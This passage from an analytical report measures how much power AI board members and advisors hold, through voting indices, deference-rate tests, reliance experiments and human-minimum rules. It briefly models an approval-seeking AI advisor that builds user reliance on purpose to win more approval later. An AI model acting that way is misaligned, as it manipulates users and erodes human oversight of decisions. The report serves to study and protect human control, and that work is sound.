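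Rusinowska and de Swart (2006), in *Generalizing and Modifying the Hoede-Bakker Index*, extended the index to cover such rules:

score = (1 / 2ⁿ) × (sum of results when the member leans yes − sum of results when the member leans no)

For the manager, the two sums are 0 and −2, so the score is 2/4, or 1/2. This is also the manager's Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Grabisch and Rusinowska note in *Influence Indices* (2007) that the score and the measure always agree if every combination of inclinations is equally likely. An analyst can therefore keep the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and apply it to inclinations instead of votes. In *Modifying the Hoede-Bakker index to the Shapley-Shubik and Holler-Packel indices* (2007), Rusinowska also allows unequal probabilities and derives a version of the score that matches the Shapley–Shubik index.

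A sole reviewer with a deference rate of 0.9 adopts the AI system's position in 90 per cent of cases, whatever their own view, and otherwise follows their own view. The reviewer's own view therefore changes the outcome in 10 per cent of cases, and the AI system's recommendation changes it in 90 per cent. This gives the reviewer an influence of 0.1 and the AI system an influence of 0.9, although the reviewer signs every decision.

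The inclination score can miss one voter's influence over another, as Grabisch and Rusinowska show with a family deciding whether to go on a bicycle trip. The mother and father follow their own inclinations, the child copies them whenever they agree, and the majority wins. All three score 1/2, although the parents sway the child and the child never sways them. The child's deference doesn't affect the result, because parents who agree already have a majority.

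Grabisch and Rusinowska propose separate indices to measure who influences whom. One index is calculated from all the combinations of initial views in which a member disagrees with another member or group. It is the fraction of those combinations in which the member votes the other's way. In the family example, the index is 1 for the influence of both parents together on the child, 1/2 for either parent alone, and 0 for the child's influence on either parent. If a director defers to an AI system at random, the expected value of the index for the AI's influence on the director is the deference rate.

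### Directors who follow SKAI

Suppose all eight members of Samruk-Kazyna's board attend, the chair breaks ties, and three of the six ordinary directors always vote as SKAI recommends. The minutes still show eight votes, and the formal scores don't change. But when we count inclinations instead, SKAI controls four votes. The other four people can lean yes or no in 16 ways, with the chair having a weight of 2 and the rest 1 each. SKAI's four votes are pivotal in 14 of these cases, all except the two in which the other four people lean the same way.

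The chair and the three independent directors are each pivotal in 2 of 16 cases, and the three followers never are. The swings add up to 14 + 4 × 2 = 22, so SKAI's share is 14/22, or 63.6 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent when nobody follows it. The chair's score falls from 0.547 to 0.125 because three colleagues follow SKAI.

| Ordinary directors who always follow SKAI | SKAI's score | SKAI's normalised share | Result goes against what most of the seven people were inclined to do |
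|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 10.7% | 11.7% of votes |
| 1 | 0.469 | 23.1% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 0.688 | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

With three followers, the people still get their way if all seven lean the same way, but with four, SKAI's choice wins even if all seven lean against it.

The calculation is the same as for AI seats that share a model, but a person who follows the AI's advice can stop at any meeting. The formal scores measure the power the directors would have if they stopped, and the inclination scores measure the power they use while they continue. An organisation needs both, because the difference between them is the power that people hold but don't use.

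### The human contribution as information

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human contribution in a different way. They use entropy, which is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. The outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. If Y is the automated system's classification of a case and Z is the action taken, the human's responsibility is

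Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If the system's classification always predicts the action, the human's responsibility is 0. If it doesn't help to predict the action at all, the human's responsibility is 1.

Suppose the sole reviewer with a deference rate of 0.9 and the AI system each lean yes half the time, independently. The action then matches the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, because the reviewer defers in 90 per cent and agrees by chance in half of the remaining 10 per cent. The entropy of the action, H(Z), is 1 bit, and its entropy given the recommendation, H(Z | Y), is 0.29 bits. The reviewer's responsibility is the ratio of the second to the first, 0.29, which is nearly three times their influence of 0.1.

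The two measures differ even more for a careful reviewer. Suppose another reviewer judges every case independently and also agrees with the system 95 per cent of the time, because both read the same evidence correctly. This reviewer's responsibility is again 0.29, but their influence is 1, because the result would have followed their view if they had disagreed. Douer and Meyer's measure shows how much the reviewer adds to what the system provides. An organisation could use it to decide whether it needs the reviewer, but it is a poor guide to whether the reviewer can stop a bad decision.

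An organisation can estimate responsibility from a log of recommendations and actions, without knowing what anyone was inclined to do. A reviewer who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 1 on both measures, so a high score on either is not evidence of good judgement.

Douer and Meyer applied their formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to a human operator. They assumed an ideal operator, who knows how reliable the system is and weighs its classification optimally against independent information. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility was below 20 per cent. When both were equally good, it was between 40 and 60 per cent, and when both were equally poor, between 60 and 80 per cent. Douer and Meyer conclude that a requirement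 to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may have little effect on the outcome.

Their result also makes low responsibility look less like a fault, because an ideal operator relies heavily on a system that is much better at the task. Responsibility rises if the operator and the system's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. With a system three times as good as the operator, a large disagreement raised responsibility from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

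Douer and Meyer also discuss an older measure that is closer to voting power. It gives each participant in a past decision a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would have made the participant's action pivotal. If the chair and five others on the eight-member board vote yes, each of the six has a responsibility of 1/2, because their vote would have been pivotal if one other person had voted differently. Douer and Meyer reject the measure as a tool for designing systems because it applies to one known event at a time.

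### Estimating the deference rate

A voting log alone isn't enough to measure how often people defer to the AI. If a director's votes match the AI's recommendations 95 per cent of the time, the deference rate could be 0, if the director would have cast the same votes without the advice, or 0.9, if the director's own views would have matched only half the time.

The organisation can ask directors to record their view before they see the advice. The deference rate is then the fraction of initial disagreements in which the director changes sides. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used this method with 348 people recruited online in Japan. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one subject, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave a first answer, read the advice of one, three or five AI systems with explanations, then gave a final answer.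 Each system was right 70 per cent of the time, and participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time.

People who initially disagreed with a single AI system switched to its answer 54 per cent of the time when predicting income, 33 per cent when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and 43 per cent when predicting whether someone would want a second date. Adding more systems didn't consistently make people switch more, but people switched more often when the systems agreed. When predicting income, they switched 84 per cent of the time if three systems agreed and 44 per cent if the systems split two to one.

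Suppose each of the six ordinary directors on Samruk-Kazyna's board deferred to SKAI at rates like these, at random and independently, while the chair never did. SKAI's score would be 0.66 at a deference rate of 0.33 and 0.86 at a rate of 0.54, even though no director always followed it. Directors' real rates could be much higher or lower, because their work differs from that of online participants guessing strangers' incomes.

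Recording a first view may itself change behaviour, since a director who has written down an opinion may be reluctant to abandon it. To avoid this, the organisation can have the AI system make a recommendation on every motion and hide it on a random half of them. If votes match the recommendation in a fraction m₀ of cases when it is hidden and m₁ when it is shown, then

deference rate = (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀)

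For example, if votes match the AI's recommendations 80 per cent of the time when voters can't see them and 95 per cent when they can, the deference rate is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

The organisation can also randomise the advice, recommending yes to some people and no to others on the same question. The deference rate is then the difference between the two groups' rates of voting yes. Herdağdelen and colleagues ran a trial of this kind, in which specialists went along with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference 86 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a deference rate of 0.72 if every decision had two options. An organisation should randomise advice only on test motions, because doing so on real decisions would give some directors bad advice.

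One board produces few votes to analyse. If the fund's board hid the recommendations on half of a year's 79 matters, the 15-point difference in the example would have a margin of error of about 14 points for a single director, so that director's true deference rate could be almost anything. Pooling the directors' votes helps only a little, because people who discuss the same motion don't vote independently. A set of several hundred test motions would give a much better estimate.

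### Harmful deference and justified agreement

A deference rate counts every change of mind, including those that correct a mistake. The analyst needs questions with known answers to identify those corrections. Tsuchiya and Baba reported how often people who initially disagreed switched to advice that was right, and how often they kept their own right answer when the advice was wrong. The table restates the second figure as the percentage who gave up a right answer.

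| Prediction | One AI: followed right advice | One AI: followed wrong advice | Three AIs in agreement: followed right advice | Three AIs in agreement: followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% | 51% | 90% | 79% |
| Reoffending | 36% | 27% | 54% | 58% |
| Second date | 42% | 44% | 59% | 68% |

People followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, and sometimes more often. This makes it hard to argue that the merits of the explanations persuaded them to switch. The comparison is imperfect because three systems tend to be wrong together on cases that also mislead people.

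Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in which the AI's advice was almost always wrong, so its accuracy was not a good reason to follow it. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could ask the AI. When the advice appeared without being requested, the rate fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

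In another experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made them ask for advice slightly less often, and raised correct answers only to 17 per cent. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident.

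The effect of advice on how often people decline to answer matters for votes. On a board where an abstention counts as a no, advice that turns "I don't know" into yes helps motions pass, even if it changes no one's firm view.

Tsuchiya and Baba's results suggest that people can't reliably tell good advice from bad, but their participants had little to check it against. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers the evidence as well. They worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on debt cases, in which a creditor usually asks for judgment because the debtor has not responded. Their AI tool advised on whether a case met each of seven legal requirements and cited the supporting passages in the file.

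Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the tool. Students with the tool were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. Students alone correctly judged whether the debtor's last payment was recent enough for the claim 78 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the tool alone and 88 per cent for students with the tool. Relying on the tool reduced the students' influence, in the technical sense, and improved their performance.

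Worledge and colleagues measured harmful reliance by comparing how often students with and without the tool were right about the requirements it got wrong. Some students with the tool accepted mistakes that students without it would have avoided, but the group with the tool still caught most of its errors. The citations may have helped, but we can't tell from the experiment because nobody used the tool without them.

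Many board motions have no known right answer, so an organisation can measure how far directors defer to the AI system on them but not whether deferring does harm. It can add test motions with a planted error, such as a contract total that doesn't match the attached invoice, and count how many directors notice the error when the AI system recommends approval.

### Overrides in courts

Evidence from real decisions is thinner. The review *Man and machine* (2026) cites a study in which judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a tool that assesses defendants before trial, 70 per cent of the time. This agreement rate doesn't show how often the judges would have made the same decision without the tool. The review also cites recent studies that report frequent overrides, and an older laboratory experiment in which algorithmic advice changed only 7 per cent of people's predictions. In a 2025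 study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, so overriding it can be a sign of skill.

A high approval rate doesn't prove deference to AI, because staff may have approved nearly everything without it. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment that the Los Angeles court had reviewed without their tool. Six had defects serious enough to require rejection, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers checked. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, though they have more than a dozen requirements to verify and the files average about 55 pages. An organisation that finds its staff approving 99 per cent of an AI system's recommendations should check how often they gave approval before the system arrived.

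### Groups that talk with an AI system

Directors also discuss motions before voting, so an AI system can influence them without recommending a vote. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with 138 groups of three people who had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, and what each knew alone pointed to a different candidate, so they had to pool their information to find the best one.

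One third of the groups had no AI help. In another third, a language model sent messages to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. The model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. It had no vote and wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 per cent of the groups without the model and in 56.5 per cent of the groups under each of the other two arrangements. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously.

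The model changed the result in many groups, but neither a formal score nor a deference rate would reflect this, because the model made no recommendation for people to follow. To measure such influence, an organisation would have to compare meetings with and without the facilitator. Boards already use AI in similar roles. Birchall reports that one company's director asks an AI system to argue against every proposed acquisition, and that Lloyds Banking Group uses an AI agent to plan board agendas and prepare analysis.

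AI members can also shift a group's language and ideas. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents described the same abstract shape to random partners for 40 rounds. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7 per cent of the words in the final shared descriptions, and people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. When agents made up one eighth of the group, which is SKAI's share of an eight-member board, they seemed to adapt to the people instead, but only three agents took part at that proportion and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

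Chen and colleagues also found that agents told to stick to their own wording made the group agree less but had more influence on the ideas in the descriptions. So whoever writes an AI board member's instructions also affects how much it sways the others. The task was a description game with no vote and nothing at stake, so the percentages don't carry over to a boardroom.

### Reliance that grows with use

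A deference rate can change over time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice and a person who follows it in a fraction ε (the Greek letter epsilon) of cases. After each round, this fraction changes to

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η (eta) is how much a message builds reliance and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. In Oberman's simplest example, the person prefers a difficult task and the system steers them to an easier one. The person can be sure of getting their way in only 1 − ε of cases, which matches the sole reviewer's influence of 0.1 at a deference rate of 0.9.

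Oberman's example uses η = 0.01. If a director started with no reliance on SKAI and reliance never faded, 79 motions at that rate would raise ε to 0.55. If reliance also faded at 0.01 per motion, ε would level off at 0.5. The value of 0.01 is only an illustration, but the model gives a good reason to repeat the measurement instead of relying on a test from the system's first month.

Oberman also asks when a system that aims for the user's approval would deliberately build reliance. Users who already defer give higher approval, so the system may accept slightly lower approval now to gain more later. With the example's numbers, this raises total approval in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. A launch check that limits each message's effect therefore can't guarantee that the person will keep their influence. A fixed cap on ε limits the loss of influence, and frequent memory resets can remove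 the incentive to build reliance, but neither undoes decisions that the system has already steered.

Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power when influence runs through advice:

- It must not depend on assumed probabilities for different goals the person might have.
- It must measure the ability to change outcomes, not the luck of liking what would have happened anyway.
- The adviser's power must be zero if its messages change nothing, and must equal that of a system acting directly if the person always complies.
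- It must allow subtraction, to give a single figure for what the person has lost.

The formal voting score fails the third condition because it gives an adviser 0 even when the person always follows the advice. The inclination score meets it, since the adviser of a sole reviewer scores 0 at a deference rate of 0 and 1 at a deference rate of 1. It also meets the second, because a swing requires the member's inclination to change the result. It meets the first for a sole reviewer, whose influence is 1 minus the deference rate whatever their goals. On a board, though, it assumes something about what the other members want, namely that their inclinations are coin tosses.

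The fourth condition is only partly met. Subtracting the chair's score with three followers from the score with none gives a loss of 0.42, but this is a loss of influence. Oberman wants the loss measured by how much worse the results are for the person, and a voting score does not measure how much anyone cares about a motion.

Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to reach their own conclusion, for example by checking the figures behind a recommendation and finding a third option. Good directors do this, and comparing votes cast with the recommendation hidden and shown would count some of their changed votes as deference. Interviews or written reasons could help distinguish deference from independent judgment. Test motions with bad advice could also help, because a director who checks the figures should follow bad advice less often than good.

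## Setting weights, quotas and human minimums

An organisation drafting its voting rule knows how much power each member should have and needs a rule that produces it. Theorists call finding that rule the inverse problem.

In the usual version, a law or charter fixes the quota, and the analyst looks for the weights that come closest to producing a target list of power shares. These shares add up to 1 and might be, for example, each town's share of a county's population. For each trial set of weights, the analyst computes every member's normalised Banzhaf index and adds up the absolute differences from the target shares. The best weights give the smallest sum.

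The sum rarely reaches zero, because a small body has few possible distributions of power. With three members and a quota above half the votes, the only possible shares are 100–0–0, 50–50–0, 60–20–20 and a third each. An organisation that wants one person to have 70 per cent and two AI systems 15 per cent each can get no closer than 60–20–20.

Larger bodies have more possible weightings, but these are harder to search. De Raaij and colleagues start with weights proportional to population. They then repeatedly pick a town at random, favouring those furthest from their target, and nudge its weight in the right direction, stopping after 1,000 steps without improvement. They found an exact method practical only for up to 12 members, which is more than most boards have.

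### Power in proportion to population

The inverse problem has had legal force in New York State since 1967. Until then, many counties had a board of supervisors that gave each town one vote, whatever its size. In Washington County, the town of Kingsbury had 11,012 inhabitants and Dresden had 426. Residents there and in Saratoga County sued, and both counties' boards proposed weighted votes.

In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals rejected two county boards' weighted voting plans because neither board had shown that its plan was fair. Following Banzhaf, the court required each supervisor's chance of casting the decisive vote to roughly match their town's share of the population. Allocating votes in proportion to population would not ensure this, since it could give one supervisor all the power and another none. Checking a plan required a computer, so a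 county that wanted weighted votes had to supply the analysis itself.

Organisations with AI members could copy that last requirement and publish the calculation before an AI system's vote takes effect. The court also left out a supervisor's influence over colleagues, which it considered legitimate. Leaving out influence suits AI members less well, because their advice may affect more votes than they cast.

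According to de Raaij and colleagues, 16 New York counties use weighted voting. In Saratoga County in 2024, the supervisor for the town of Day had 819 votes and the supervisor for Halfmoon had 25,662.

The results are sometimes rough. In 1972 Nassau County used a computer analysis to divide 130 votes among six supervisors, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York recounts in *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1993). Under simple majority, Long Beach and Glen Cove each had 5.6 per cent of the power, but only 2.3 and 1.8 per cent of the population respectively. Hempstead had 56 per cent of the population, but its two supervisors together had 70 votes and needed 71. A state court objected that they still could not pass anything alone.

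Federal courts have been less receptive to the index. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989), considered a board on which three citywide officials had two votes each and the five borough presidents had one each. New York City used the Banzhaf index to argue that the largest inequality between voters was 30.8 per cent. The Court preferred a method based on population per representative, which gave 78 per cent, and struck the arrangement down. It called the index theoretical and objected that it "stops short of examining the actual day-to-day operations" of the board. Voters in Nassau County relied on this judgment in the *Jackson* case and won a ruling that the county's weighted voting was unconstitutional.

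The Supreme Court's objection resembles Gelman and colleagues' criticism of the coin-toss model. A board can answer part of that objection by publishing deference tests alongside its formal scores.

### How Victor got a veto

Ontario County has a board of 21 supervisors and hired one of de Raaij's co-authors to calculate weights for four quotas. The largest town, Victor, has 14.1 per cent of the population. It received 13.2 per cent of the votes for simple-majority decisions and 14.9 per cent for those that need two thirds. For decisions that need three quarters, it received 26.5 per cent, which gave it a veto because the other members together have less than three quarters of the votes. The second-largest town, with 12.6 per cent of the population, got 11.6 per cent of the votes.

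These weights meet the legal standard almost perfectly, since every town's share of Banzhaf power matches its share of the population to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. But Judge Breitel, dissenting in *Iannucci*, had called a plan that let one town veto legislation through a single representative "patently defective".

The cause is the coin-toss assumption. If 21 members with equal votes toss coins, at least three quarters of them vote yes only 1.3 per cent of the time. In the few divisions that come close to the quota, nearly all the large towns have already voted yes, so a large town is hardly more likely to be decisive than a medium-sized one. As the quota rises, the largest town therefore needs more votes to stay ahead, and in the extreme case of unanimity all members have equal power whatever their weights. A veto also adds little to a member's score on the index, as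 with the Security Council's permanent members. Victor's score of 1 on Coleman's power to prevent would have shown the problem immediately.

In a local law, Livingston County (1992) set separate weights for simple-majority and two-thirds votes. Its largest town, Livonia, needed 11.5 per cent of the votes under a simple majority and 12.1 per cent under a two-thirds rule to have the same 11.8 per cent of the power.

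When the executive directors of the International Monetary Fund decide by an 85 per cent majority, the United States has 17.5 per cent of the votes but only 6.5 per cent of the Banzhaf power. De Raaij and colleagues cite Leech's estimate that the United States would need 67.5 per cent of the votes to have 17.5 per cent of the power.

### An index that adjusts to the quota

De Raaij and colleagues propose a small change called the adaptive Banzhaf index. Each member still votes independently, but the probability of a yes equals the quota instead of one half. If a motion needs three quarters of the votes, each member votes yes three times in four. Close votes are then common, as they are under simple majority with coin tosses. For decisions on Samruk-Kazyna's board that need a three-quarters majority, or six of eight votes, SKAI scores 0.164 with coin tosses and 0.311 with the adjustment.

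They prove that as a body grows, with no member's weight above a fixed limit, the ratio of two members' adaptive scores approaches the ratio of their weights. The weights that keep recurring must have no common divisor greater than 1, which excludes cases like Luxembourg's, where one member has an odd number of votes and the rest have even numbers. Among indices that treat members alike and assume independent votes, only the adaptive index has this property at every quota. Large towns then no longer need extra votes to reach their target.

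The proof covers very large bodies, so they also tested the adaptive index on the 16 New York counties at a three-quarters quota. With the ordinary index, the largest town in each of seven counties got a veto despite having less than a quarter of the population. With the adaptive index, the weights were much closer to population in all 16. The remaining error was in Hamilton County, where the largest town has just over a quarter of the population but its votes fell just short of a veto.

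The adaptive index does not rule out undeserved vetoes. De Raaij and colleagues prove that for any quota above half and any fixed probability of a yes, there is a body in which exactly optimal weights give a town with a tiny population a veto. Their examples depend on finely balanced numbers, and they conjecture that almost no realistic target would produce such a veto when the probability of a yes is close to the quota.

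They acknowledge that the index also has a drawback for small bodies. On the committee where one person has 2 votes and two AI systems have 1 each, quotas of 60 and 70 per cent of the votes give the same winning coalitions, but the person's share of the adaptive power is 63.6 per cent at the lower quota and 68.4 per cent at the higher one.

Approval chains make this worse. If five equal gates must all approve, and a total wins when it exceeds the quota, any quota from 80 per cent up to just below 100 describes the rule. Each gate's adaptive score can then be anything from 0.41 to almost 1, depending on the quota chosen. The adaptive index therefore works well for setting weights in a large body with a high quota, but poorly for scoring a short chain. An organisation that keeps minutes can also check whether its members vote yes more often when the quota is higher, as the index assumes.

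### A target for the human side

Suppose an organisation wants people to hold at least two thirds of the power on a board of five people and four AI seats. The AI seats run on the same model and vote as a bloc. With one vote per seat and a quota of five, people hold 25 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index. To reach its target without changing the weights, the organisation can also require yes votes from at least three of the five people.

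A motion the bloc supports now needs three human votes instead of one. The bloc is pivotal when exactly three or four people vote yes, which happens in 15 of 32 cases. Each person is pivotal in 7 of 32. In six of these, the bloc and two of the other four people vote yes, and in the seventh, the bloc votes no and the other four all vote yes. There are 15 + 5 × 7 = 50 swings in total, and people have 35 of them, or 70 per cent. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the human share rises from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent.

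However, the condition gives people no new way to pass a motion. If the bloc votes no, all five people must still vote yes. The body also passes fewer motions, because the bloc can no longer carry one with the support of one or two people. The table compares this rule with four others, treating the votes of the bloc and each person as independent coin tosses.

| Rule | Human share | People needed if the bloc votes yes | People needed if the bloc votes no | Bloc's power to prevent | Bloc's power to initiate | Motions that pass | Result goes against most of the people |
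|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the nine votes | 25% | 1 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 50% | 46.9% |
| The same, plus a majority of the people | 70% | 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| The bloc has two votes, quota 4 of 7 | 66.7% | 2 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 50% | 31.3% |
| The bloc has one vote, quota 4 of 6 | 83.3% | 3 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| The bloc has no vote, quota 3 of 5 | 100% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

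Requiring a human majority mostly removes the bloc's power to pass motions but barely reduces its power to block them. This requirement suits a body that authorises something dangerous, where a wrong refusal does little harm. It would be a bad rule for a committee that decides whether to switch off a faulty system.

Suppose any four people who agree can overrule the bloc, either to pass a motion or to defeat it, and the nine-vote count applies otherwise. The same coalitions then win as when the bloc has two votes. If the organisation instead requires a human majority and also lets any four people pass a motion, the same coalitions win as when the bloc has one vote. An organisation may therefore be able to get the same distribution of power by capping the bloc's votes or by letting people overrule it, and can choose whichever rule its members find easier to follow.

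The European Union's Council combines several of these devices. Under the rule that Petróczy and Csató analyse, a motion needs 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the population, but 24 countries can pass one whatever their population. Only 13.2 per cent of the possible combinations of countries can pass a motion. They found that other thresholds could raise this to 20.8 per cent while changing no country's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 3.5 per cent of its value. Anyone who adds a human-majority condition should likewise try nearby quotas, since these may restore some of the committee's lost ability to act without changing members' power much.

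Nassau County's charter once barred the supervisors of any one town from casting more than half of the board's votes. According to *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*, Hempstead had 57.12 per cent of the population but 49.6 per cent of the votes, and in 1970 the state's highest court held that this violated equal protection because Hempstead's residents lost representation. An AI system represents no residents, so capping its votes does not deprive anyone of representation in this way.

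Capping AI systems' share of the votes doesn't always cap their power. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that large members' Shapley–Shubik power can't be much greater than their share of the votes, but their Banzhaf power can be many times greater. In one example, a member with 5 per cent of the votes has nearly all the Banzhaf power. At a shareholders' meeting with thousands of small holders, limiting AI systems to 5 per cent of the votes might restrain them very little. On a board of nine, an analyst can compute each member's power directly.

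Removing the AI seats' votes may be the safest choice in the table, depending on how people treat the AI system's advice. If two of the five people always follow its recommendation, it has a score of 0.75 even without a vote, and if three do, it decides every outcome.

### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes fields, such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They want each field's threshold to reflect its need for legitimacy and for the ability to reverse course. They also suggest that NIST, the US standards agency, could treat the composition of coalitions as one dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

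Human minimums are a sound idea, but one stated as a single figure is easy to meet without keeping people in control. Suppose a regulator requires at least one person in every winning coalition. The nine-member board, with five people and a bloc of four AI votes, already complies under simple majority because the bloc needs a fifth vote. Yet the bloc and any one person can outvote the other four people.

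If the regulator instead requires every winning coalition to include a majority of the people, the rule with a human majority complies. The bloc can still stop any motion that lacks the support of all five people, because the requirement covers only the groups that pass motions. A minimum should also cover the groups that can block them.

Setting a minimum for the human share of power can lead to the mistake that gave Victor its veto. If five people and one AI system must all agree, the human share is 83.3 per cent, the same as under the rule that gives the bloc one vote, but nothing can pass without the AI system. A person or program told only to reach 80 per cent would have no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

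Deference can also undo a human minimum without changing the rule. Suppose that on the nine-member board with a human majority, two of the five people always follow the AI seats. Together they form a bloc of six votes, which needs only one more person to pass a motion, and no motion can pass without it. The bloc's share of the power rises to 70 per cent and the other three people's falls to 30, although the minutes still list at least three people in favour of every decision.

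RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) warns that people tend to favor an automated system's suggestions even over correct information that contradicts them. It distinguishes acting on flawed advice from failing to act when the system misses something. Requiring human signatures does not prevent either error. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the policy institute IAPS, gives the example of a commander who formally authorizes the use of force after the AI system has already shaped how the decision is framed.

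An organisation can protect itself better by setting several conditions at once. On the nine-member board, for example, no motion should pass without the support of at least three of the five people, and the AI seats should not be able to stop a motion that four people support. Seats that share a model should count as one voter, and the measured deference rate should stay below a stated limit. The rule that gives the bloc one vote meets the first two conditions, but it passes about a third of motions instead of half.

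In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says that his team is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model affects human decision-making. Such an audit would need the same information as an organisation's own report on its voting rule.

### A one-page report

The report should fit on one page and start with the rule, the date and the class of decision. The example below covers simple-majority decisions of Samruk-Kazyna's board as elected in April 2026, with all eight members present. It uses the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which treats power as influence. One column gives the chair a casting vote and the other doesn't, and the fund could delete one after checking its charter.

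| Entry | Chair breaks ties | No casting vote |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 5 of 8, or 4 including the chair | 5 of 8 |
| Settled share: human votes alone fix the result | 76.6% | 72.7% |
| Score of the people as one bloc | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest and highest human scores | 0.234 and 0.547 | 0.273 for all |
| Fewest people who can pass a motion with SKAI | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest people who can block a motion with SKAI | 3 | 3 |
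| SKAI's power to prevent | 0.234 | 0.376 |
| SKAI's power to initiate | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| Result goes against most of the people | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| Joint score of SKAI and a second AI seat on the same model, if the board added one | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| SKAI's score if three ordinary directors always follow it | 0.875 | 0.938 |

The last row is hypothetical. Once the fund has tested its directors, it should replace the three followers with the measured deference rate. Decisions that require a three-quarters majority need their own page, as Livingston County's two sets of weights do.

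New York's counties recalculate their weights when a new census appears. Ten years would be far too long for Samruk-Kazyna, whose board changed seven times in little more than a year. The report should therefore list the events that require a new calculation:

- A member joins or leaves, or regular absences change the usual attendance.
- The charter changes a quota, the quorum or the casting vote.
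- A court or regulator rules on the AI system's seat.
- The supplier replaces the model, or someone changes its instructions or takes over writing them.
- Two AI seats start to share a model, or directors start to take advice from the model that holds a seat.
- A new test shows a different deference rate. The organisation should run one at least once a year.
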